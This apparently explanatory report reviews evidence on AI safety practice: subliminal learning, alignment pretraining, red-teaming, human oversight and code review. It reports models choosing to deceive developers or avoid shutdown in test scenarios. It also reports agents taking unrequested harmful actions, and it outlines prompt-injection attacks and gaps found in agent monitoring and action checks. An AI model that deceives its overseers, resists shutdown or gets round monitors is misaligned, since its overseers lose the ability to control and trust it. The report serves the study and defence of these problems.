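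It is unclear how often this happens in practice. The *LoRA Artifact* paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Some of the most reliable results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method, the paper notes, OpenAI doesn't disclose. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that the trait can also disappear if the student's general instructions differ between training and testing.

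Filtering the data by topic may not help, because there is nothing suspicious to remove. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which traits survived even when researchers paraphrased the text. It studies a penalty for moving away from the original model, similar to the one in RLHF. Another method adds the instruction that produced the trait to the training examples, but this requires the developer to know the trait. Testing for one expected trait could also miss others, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that student models may pick up related traits instead.

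### Training that lasts

Safety training doesn't always fade, and developers may be able to make it last by starting before the model becomes an assistant. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time.

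Filtering out most discussion of AI, which removed about 9% of the pretraining data, lowered the rate of misaligned actions to 31%. Adding about 1% as much data in synthetic documents that showed AI systems behaving well lowered it to 9%. The researchers had based these documents on the test scenarios, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on scenarios they had held back. All the models then went through the same later training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with the extra documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

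Adding a tenth as many documents, all at the end of pretraining, worked almost as well as adding the full set throughout. In another comparison after this later training, the model with fewer documents chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model with the full set. Documents about badly behaved AI raised the base model's rate from 45% to 51%, but after the later training that model behaved better than the ordinary one.

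Tice and colleagues ran each kind of pretraining only once, and they tested the models on choosing between two written options, which is much simpler than acting in the world. The extra documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that later training doesn't always erase earlier influence.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, had less success with a similar method. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model either on documents that favoured compassion towards animals or on questions and answers with a similar message. They then gave both versions ordinary training unrelated to animals and scored the models' moral reasoning on 26 questions.

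| Unrelated examples added | Score after documents | Score after questions and answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' advantage was gone after 5,000 examples, whereas the effect in the other experiment survived millions of conversations. Brazilek and Tidmarsh started with a model that was already an assistant, and they suggest that this order of training may explain the difference. They also used far less data, about 5 million tokens of documents. The table doesn't show that the animal training lost all its influence, since both versions had received some of that training and the second version's score rose. The documents also made models more compassionate towards people, and in a separate test that effect persisted after further training.

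Introducing safety interventions as early as possible isn't always best. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared models of 1.7 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens. Three had refusals and rewritten versions of harmful text added to their training, either from the start, after 20% of pretraining or after 60%. A fourth was trained only on text already judged safe. With ordinary text generation, the base models were safest when the interventions began at 20% or 60%. After harmless fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at about 20% gave the best results. But starting at the beginning worked best with a procedure that steers the model away from text it has learned to mark as harmful.

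A model that starts seeing safety data earlier also sees more of it in total, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate timing. But if the amount were what mattered, the models that started at the beginning should have been the safest throughout, and they weren't. A large training effort is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for influence. How much a model changes depends on what it can learn from the data that it can't learn from the rest of its training, and on what it has already learned when it sees the data. Whether the change lasts also depends on later training, which another company may do.

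## When does red-teaming change the system it tests?

Developers usually train on the preference labels they collect, but a red-team finding changes the system only after several more steps. A tester has to find a failure, report it so that others can reproduce it, and convince the developer that it matters. The developer then has to fix it and retest the system on cases that the people who made the fix haven't seen. Without that retest, the developer may not notice that the fix blocked one example but left the underlying weakness in place. If each of these five steps succeeded 80% of the time, only about a third of the system's failures would end in a fix shown to work (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

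People can spend hours testing a system without changing it. Two testers may each spend a week on the same failure. A report may describe behaviour that the developer considers acceptable. The developer may also overrule its testers, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update.

Testers may also work on a version that nobody will use. xAI (2026) gave outside evaluators an early version of its Grok 4.20 model. Early access leaves time to fix problems, but further training can weaken old safeguards or introduce new failures, so the important tests need to be repeated on the final version.

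### 38,961 attacks

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at Anthropic in which 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get an AI assistant to say something harmful. At each turn the assistant offered two responses, and the worker picked the more harmful one. Anthropic used these choices to train a reward model that scored harmless responses higher, so the testers' work could go into training without anyone having to accept a report first. The training labels came only from the 17,739 attacks on one model. Anthropic used the other 21,222 to measure how well various models resisted attack.

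Anthropic used the reward model to pick the two most harmless of 16 responses written by a language model and, separately, to train the language model with RLHF. The workers found the system that picked from 16 responses hardest to attack, by both their own ratings and the reward model's scores. Showing a model examples of good behaviour made little difference. The attacks therefore helped Anthropic build a system that was harder to attack, although the system resisted attacks partly by being evasive.

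The evidence for RLHF is weaker. Larger RLHF models got better harmlessness scores, but Anthropic had trained them to maximise those scores, and the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

The attacks were also less varied than one might expect from their number. About 50 people made roughly 80% of them. Anthropic paid most workers for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some workers reused one question with a word or two changed. The researchers saw no attempts to make the models write harmful programs, even though the models had learned partly from computer code. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff found a type of successful attack that was missing from the published dataset.

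People also disagreed about which attacks had worked. Three reviewers rated each of 1,000 conversations on the five-point scale the attackers had used. Agreement among the attacker and the three reviewers, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.32, where zero is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure. Developers can easily justify not acting on a disputed finding.

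### Why more attempts may find nothing new

Automated attackers repeat themselves too. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports three runs in which an attacker adapted to a defending model that went through 12 updates. The attacker became much more successful in every run, while a ratio measuring the variety of its attacks fell to about 0.62 (values below 1 indicate less variety). Rewarding an attacker for success can lead it to repeat what works, much as paying crowdworkers by the set can.

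Developers try to counteract this. According to *AutoPI* (2026), Google DeepMind rewards its automated red-teamer for fundamentally different techniques rather than new wordings, and OpenAI requires its own to avoid settling into a single style.

*AutoPI* concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by an adaptive attacker in 60% of test scenarios. When the researchers restricted the attacker to one family of techniques, the model withstood it in only 36%. The restricted attacker succeeded more often with techniques that the unrestricted attacker could also have used, so the original 150 attempts had evidently left a lot unexplored, even within that one family.

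A fix can also lower the success rate of attacks while leaving most vulnerabilities in place. *AutoPI* compared three defences, and the one that lowered that rate most removed only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities. Another removed 18.8%. None of the three reduced the number of techniques that worked at least some of the time. The paper also cites research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. In that research, training on a wider range of techniques made models more resistant to unfamiliar attacks, even when the amount of training data stayed the same.

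One way to measure variety is the chance that two findings picked at random belong to different categories, which *ASPIRE* (2026) uses to assess automated red-teaming. If pₖ is the share of findings in category k, this chance is

1 − Σ pₖ²

A team with 1,000 findings, 950 in one category and 50 in another, scores about 0.1, while a team with 50 findings spread evenly over ten categories scores 0.9. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) also counts only distinct, confirmed failures per unit of time and checks whether each one can be triggered again, so repeating near-identical prompts does not raise the count.

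These measures describe what testers found, but a developer also needs to know what they missed. A method ecologists use to count animals can estimate the total number of flaws. Suppose two teams test the same system independently, and one finds 20 flaws and the other 15. If 10 flaws appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30, of which the teams have found 25. If only three appear on both, the estimate is 100, and the teams have found 32. Both cases could involve the same number of hours and attempts. The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

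### Is red-teaming security theatre?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue that red-teaming comes close to "security theatre" when companies and governments present it as an answer to every risk. The term describes measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. They studied six exercises, including one at the hacker conference DEF CON and tests of models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Every exercise found harmful behaviour, including some that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, but none led the developer to withhold a model.

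The developers proposed or made various repairs but often gave no details, so Feffer and colleagues found it hard to tell whether the repairs had dealt with the problems. The researchers also say that a company's own team may never recommend blocking a release because of conflicting interests, and that an outside team that would recommend it often has no power to make it happen.

Giving each tester more time may improve coverage. The crowdworkers and conference visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task and tended to stay in areas where attacks succeeded easily. Expert teams, two of which worked over six or seven months, explored other risks in more detail. But the experts also knew more, so the difference isn't necessarily due to the extra time.

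The charge of theatre is too strong to apply to all six cases, because one of them, Anthropic's crowdworker exercise, produced labels that made a later system harder to attack. Feffer and colleagues also had to rely on what companies had published, and a company may have fixed more than it disclosed. Their criticism is most convincing as a complaint about evidence. If outsiders know that experts tested a model for six months but not what the developer did about the findings, they can't tell whether the testing made the model safer.

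Microsoft's account of testing its own products, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well current red-teaming works. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that testers focus too narrowly on technical flaws in models. If a failure comes from how an organisation uses a model, searching the model more thoroughly may not find it.

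### What recent reports disclose

In the system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. That equals one Nvidia A100 chip running for about 80 years. The figure measures only the computing used. To judge whether the search changed the system, a reader would also need to know how many jailbreaks OpenAI found, which ones it fixed and whether the fixes worked on new attacks.

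Some much smaller exercises have clearer results. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that one employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents. The employee found several new vulnerabilities, some of which have since been patched.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a similar exercise, in which two people found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring within three weeks. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards (Reuters, *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, 2026), but METR has not evaluated that statement. OpenAI was already changing its monitoring during the exercise, so it might have made some of the improvements anyway. To find out what the testers contributed, someone would need to compare OpenAI's plans before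 their report with what it did afterwards.

### Apollo's test of Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands on a user's computer. Its *auto mode* replaces most requests for the user's permission with an automatic check that allows or blocks each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing the check.

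Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of attacks that had got past the check. Anthropic then strengthened the check, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) confirms that Anthropic implemented the recommendations but gives no miss rates.

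On the unseen attacks, the strengthened check caught about half of those the original check had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Suppose the unseen set contained 1,000 attacks and also had an initial miss rate of 12%. The old check would have missed 120. The new one would catch 60 of these but miss about 18 of the 880 that the old one had caught, for a total of 78 misses, or nearly 8%. The reported 7% is slightly lower, as expected for a figure that includes attacks Anthropic had studied. Anthropic doesn't give the miss rate for the unseen attacks alone, which would be a fairer test. It doesn't give the number of attacks either, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error.

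The 2% loss matters more than it looks because the check caught far more attacks than it missed. At the same rates of gain and loss, a check that initially missed less than about 4% of attacks would have become worse.

Chance could explain part of the 50% gain. If the check's decisions vary from one run to the next, an unchanged check would catch some of its old misses on a second attempt, but it would also lose about as many of its old catches. In the example, the check gains 60 catches and loses 18, so random variation can't easily account for the whole improvement.

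Anthropic had an interest in good results, since it published them while making auto mode the default, and Apollo wants other developers to hire it for similar tests. Apollo designed the attacks to expose failures, so the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use, as Anthropic says. Anthropic doesn't say whether the strengthened check blocks harmless actions more often, which matters because blocking more of everything would also lower the miss rate. Despite these gaps, the test links two weeks of work to a specific change and a measured effect on unseen attacks, which a count of attempts can't do.

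Anthropic compared the check with 1,053 human testers in a separate experiment, and it also commissioned a prompt-injection test from another company, Trajectory Labs. In that test, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode, but the attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. If all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. If repeated attempts at a scenario nearly always have the same result, the effective number of attempts is closer to 72, and the limit rises to about 4%.

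Auto mode may not have contributed much to this result. Without it or any other added safeguard, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, and attacks designed for the newer ones might succeed more often.

### Testing that changes only the decision

Red-teaming that finds nothing to fix leaves the model unchanged, but it can still help a developer decide whether to release it. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and its red team would discover the danger 80% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 2%, since 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.90) ≈ 0.02. A company that accepts a risk of up to 5% would then release the model, but would have held it back without the test.

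If the company would have accepted a risk of 20%, the clean result made no difference to its decision. A bad result could have changed the decision, but only if the company was prepared to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues recommend asking before an exercise how much risk would be acceptable. If a company publishes its answer in advance, others can check whether the test could have changed the decision, whereas a limit set afterwards can be chosen to fit the results.

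A developer can also release a model on stricter terms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the company found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Anthropic still chose safeguards with a wider margin, which also block some harmless requests, because the model was better at cybersecurity tasks than its predecessors. It offered Mythos 5.1, a version with looser safeguards, only to vetted users.

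Findings can also be useful for later models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of red-teaming as a possible "precursor" to automated, quantitative tests. If a developer turns one tester's discovery into a test that every new model has to pass, an afternoon of testing could affect releases for years.

Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a single jailbreak technique prompted the US government to impose export controls on both models in 2026. The models returned at the start of July, and Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. That is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the reported problem, but it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle unreported techniques.

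## Do human reviewers catch errors when they are tested?

Some faults remain after training and red-teaming, so reviewers try to catch them once a system is in use. Researchers measure how many faults reviewers catch by showing them items known to be wrong.

### One dangerous command per session

Claude Code normally asks for permission before it runs a command, and in everyday use people approve 97% of these requests. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment on how people respond to dangerous requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command, which did no damage if approved.

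The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, and the other figures can be calculated from the totals.

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

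With no automatic check, the testers stopped 143 dangerous commands. The check alone would have stopped 89.0% of the dangerous commands and missed 116. The testers would have caught only six of those, raising the share stopped to 89.6%. If they had been as likely to catch the commands the check missed as any others, they would have caught about 16. They seem to have noticed mostly the commands that were easiest to recognise.

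Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The check blocked about the same share early and late. Habit or fatigue is the obvious explanation for the testers' drop, but part of it could reflect which testers were still working, because people who click through requests quickly may reach the fiftieth more often and Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the command appeared.

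The testers had no projects at risk, and a developer might read more carefully when a command could delete months of work. But people who know they are being tested are probably more careful than usual. As with Apollo's test of auto mode, Anthropic had an interest in a good result and doesn't report how often the check blocked harmless commands.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode, perhaps based on the task.

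### Automation bias

Many reviewers have to decide whether to accept a machine's conclusion. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on how it affects doctors. In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

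Those radiologists were not treating real patients, and the supposed AI made far more mistakes than systems in clinical use do. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead even experts, but not how often it does so at work.

An AI system can also mislead a reviewer by failing to flag a problem. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that readers treated the absence of a prompt as a sign that nothing was wrong.

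Training may not prevent this. In another trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received a language model's suggestions on six written cases. For half of the doctors, the suggestions contained serious errors in three of the cases, and these doctors reasoned less accurately than the other half. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. The problem is also not specific to AI. When researchers attributed the same wrong advice to either an AI system or a human expert, it harmed doctors' accuracy about equally.

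People who supervise AI agents also miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes left a defect with no visible sign of failure. Those who missed a defect were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

A better display doesn't necessarily make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. A company that measured only speed and confidence would have thought the new interface improved oversight.

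*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks and indirect measures. That is a good reason not to apply any one study's catch rate to a workplace. For example, a developer who knows a codebase might notice a defect that a study participant new to the code would miss.

### More time and a chance to look things up

Reviewers might do better if they could question the system or research its answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Confirmation bias*. They first asked 192 people four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave an initial answer, questioned an OpenAI language model for as long as they liked, and could then change their answer. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its direct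 answers were right on three of each person's four questions.

The participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after consulting the model, but accepting the model's direct answer every time would have given 75%. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, a catch rate of 38%. Their overall accuracy implies that they were wrong on roughly 100 of the 576 questions that it had got right. They therefore influenced the answers in both directions, and on balance made them less accurate than the model's own.

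Some of the 72 corrections were partly luck. In 20 cases the model supported the correct answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when asked directly. In 40 others, people drew out contradictions, worked out the answer by probing the model in different ways, or did both. Careful questioning can therefore help people catch errors, though the researchers doubt that looking for contradictions would expose the errors of a model that was wrong but consistent.

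Half the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. Their overall accuracy was not significantly better than the other half's (73% compared with 69%), but they did better on the questions the model got wrong. That last comparison was exploratory, so it needs repeating, though it makes sense that someone who has read a case for each answer would be less inclined to accept the model's choice.

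Recchia and colleagues then recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then did about 20 minutes of online research. If they all used the suggested time, the research took nearly 1,700 hours in total. Their final answers were right 74% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4's answers alone. In a group that also had a list of points to research, written by GPT-4, the final answers were right 73% of the time. Experts thought that only about 40% of those points were likely to help.

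On average, doing research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This happened even in a later group who received a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. A wrong answer can come with several true statements, and someone who confirms them may trust the conclusion more.

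Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers, and they were right 73% of the time. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two scored only 50% and 58%. Because the group was so small and people were not randomly assigned to it, these results do not show that seeing the AI's answers lowered anyone's score. But the scores of people who had seen them were much closer together, as one would expect if most of them usually ended up agreeing with the AI.

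### Reviewers with preferences of their own

A reviewer can also reject a machine's advice for bad reasons. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI. In 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants for jobs and loans. They added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a sum of money to return to a lender. The researchers used the results to train AI models to predict how well an applicant would do. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models did not use either.

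The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. The researchers told AI users which kind they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Users of either AI could overrule any recommendation.

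The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI's overall grades clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

The AI still affected whom the professionals chose. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the advantage for women disappeared, and with the generic AI, it became an advantage for men. The fair AI did not reduce the preference for Germans. The professionals' own stated preferences affected their choices about equally in all three conditions, so the AI's influence added to that of their preferences without replacing it.

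These reviewers had causal power and knew about the problem, two of the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues describe. But their preferences about whom to hire or lend to did not always fit the aim of preventing discrimination. Some of their changes replaced a fair recommendation with a biased choice, yet an employer who looked only at how often the reviewers overruled the AI might have concluded that they were checking it carefully.

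The researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed, which gave them little reason to resist discrimination. Most would have earned more by following either AI every time. The experiment therefore shows that authority and a warning aren't enough to prevent discrimination. It doesn't show that the same people would fail if preventing it were their job. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, also recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

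### When a person improves on the machine

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the spread of scores. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

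People and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
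| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have no good basis for deciding when the AI is wrong.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview of the psychological research, gives the hypothetical example of a medical AI that is right about 90% of patients and doctors who are right about 80%. If there are only two possible diagnoses and the AI's mistakes are independent of the doctors', the AI and a doctor would disagree about 26 patients in every 100, and the AI would be right about 18 of them. A doctor who overruled the AI every time they disagreed would do more harm than good. To improve the results, doctors need some way of recognising the eight patients they are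 right about. The overview also warns that a doctor's presence can make patients trust the system more even if it doesn't make the diagnoses any better.

A real trial had a similar result. According to Sánchez, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 did modestly improve doctors' performance.

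Average accuracy isn't always the right measure of oversight. Suppose a reviewer turns 30 correct decisions into mistakes that cost €100 each, but stops one mistake that would have cost €100,000. The reviewer has made the decisions less accurate but saved a net €97,000. A meta-analysis of average performance can miss this kind of benefit, and so can a small experiment if serious mistakes are rare.

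Results for newer AI are similar overall. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse studies of generative AI, few of which were the same as before. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the much smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so they may have missed some of the agents' errors.

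People and AI tended to do better together when they handled different parts of a task. This association was significant in the newer analysis, but only three experiments in the earlier one had divided the work in advance, too few for a clear answer. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference in the earlier analysis. In the newer one, people gained more from working with the AI, compared with working alone, when the AI gave explanations. These comparisons are between different experiments, so other differences between them could account for the results.

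People can also contribute knowledge that the model lacks. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people using a language model did better than either people or the model alone. They found signs that, on factual questions, people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This division of work improves the results without anyone evaluating the model's reasoning, but the advantage will shrink as models learn more of what people know.

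Reviewers could also reach their own answer before they see the AI's. Ten people researched Recchia and colleagues' questions without AI and were right 73% of the time. If their mistakes were independent of the AI's, they would disagree with it on 73% of the questions it got wrong, and someone could examine those answers more closely. They would also disagree on 27% of the questions it got right, which would create a lot of extra work. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, because questions that are hard for people may also be hard for AI.

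Breast screening offers some evidence for this approach. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which radiologists examined mammograms without seeing the AI's results. A high enough AI risk score sent a case to joint discussion even if no radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than the conventional procedure. The radiologists could not copy the AI's mistakes in their first reading, and the discussion gave them another chance to find cancers they had missed.

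### Less reading and more cancers found

A Swedish trial reduced the amount of human review and found more cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas.

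Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, according to Sánchez. Its sensitivity, the share of cancers found at screening rather than later, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that interim results had shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload.

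Women in the AI group also had 12% fewer interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. The difference was not statistically significant, and the plausible range was from 35% fewer to 18% more. The main concern about having fewer radiologists read the images was a substantial increase in these cancers, and the trial shows that this did not happen.

Judging the two kinds of screening by hours of human review would have favored the worse one. But the trial doesn't show how much the radiologists contributed, because the AI changed several things at once. It determined how many people read each image, highlighted where they should look, and may have left them more time for difficult cases. Any of these changes could explain why more cancers were found. The trial also had no group screened by AI alone, so the results don't show how many cancers the radiologists found that the AI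 would have missed, or how many of its false alarms they dismissed.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compares Google's AI alone with a human reader on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The AI detected 54.1% of the cancers that appeared over 39 months and the first human reader detected 43.7%, although the AI also raised slightly more false alarms. This comparison doesn't show what a radiologist would add to the AI, since the two could have found different cancers. The health service is now recruiting for a larger trial of AI-assisted screening and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). To isolate the radiologists' contribution, researchers could record the AI's decision on each mammogram before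 a radiologist sees it, then follow the women to find out which of the radiologist's changes were right.

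## What happens to human review as AI output grows?

In most experiments on review, the researchers decide how many items each person checks. At work, an AI system can produce more than its reviewers have time to read, so somebody has to decide what goes unread. Software development is the best place to study this because programmers review one another's work on platforms that log each step.

A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a *pull request*, a set of proposed edits with a description. Colleagues can comment on it, ask for changes or approve it. Someone then merges it, which adds the edits to the program. The log records who approved the request and whether they wrote anything, but not how carefully they read it.

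### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

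The number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

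People reviewed a smaller share of pull requests than before, but a count of their reviews would have shown an increase. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests, and people reviewed about 2.4 times as many as before. The number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold.

Reviewers approved nearly all of their extra pull requests without comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. A reviewer may read a good change carefully and have nothing to say. But if reviewers had read as carefully as before, and the changes had been of similar quality, comments should have increased along with the number of pull requests.

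Automated reviewers may have made some of the comments people used to make, or people may have read less closely. Either seems more likely than AI-written changes needing fewer comments, because when He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments than the others.

The company kept up as more of the work bypassed written human review, and late in the study it began approving some pull requests automatically. It did not review faster. Among merged pull requests that received a written human review, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first edit to merging in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the surge.

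### Did the lost review matter?

As review coverage fell, the share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. If human review had been stopping many serious faults, that share should have risen. Developers were more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after an AI-written change than after another change, but they were also more likely to submit a new feature, by nearly the same amount, so they seem to have been doing more work in general, not just more cleanup.

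The lost review may have added little. Reviewers may have stopped reading changes they would have approved anyway, and automated reviewers may have caught the faults that people would have found in the rest. Half of all pull requests were already being approved without comment before the surge, so in many cases human review may not have influenced the code even then.

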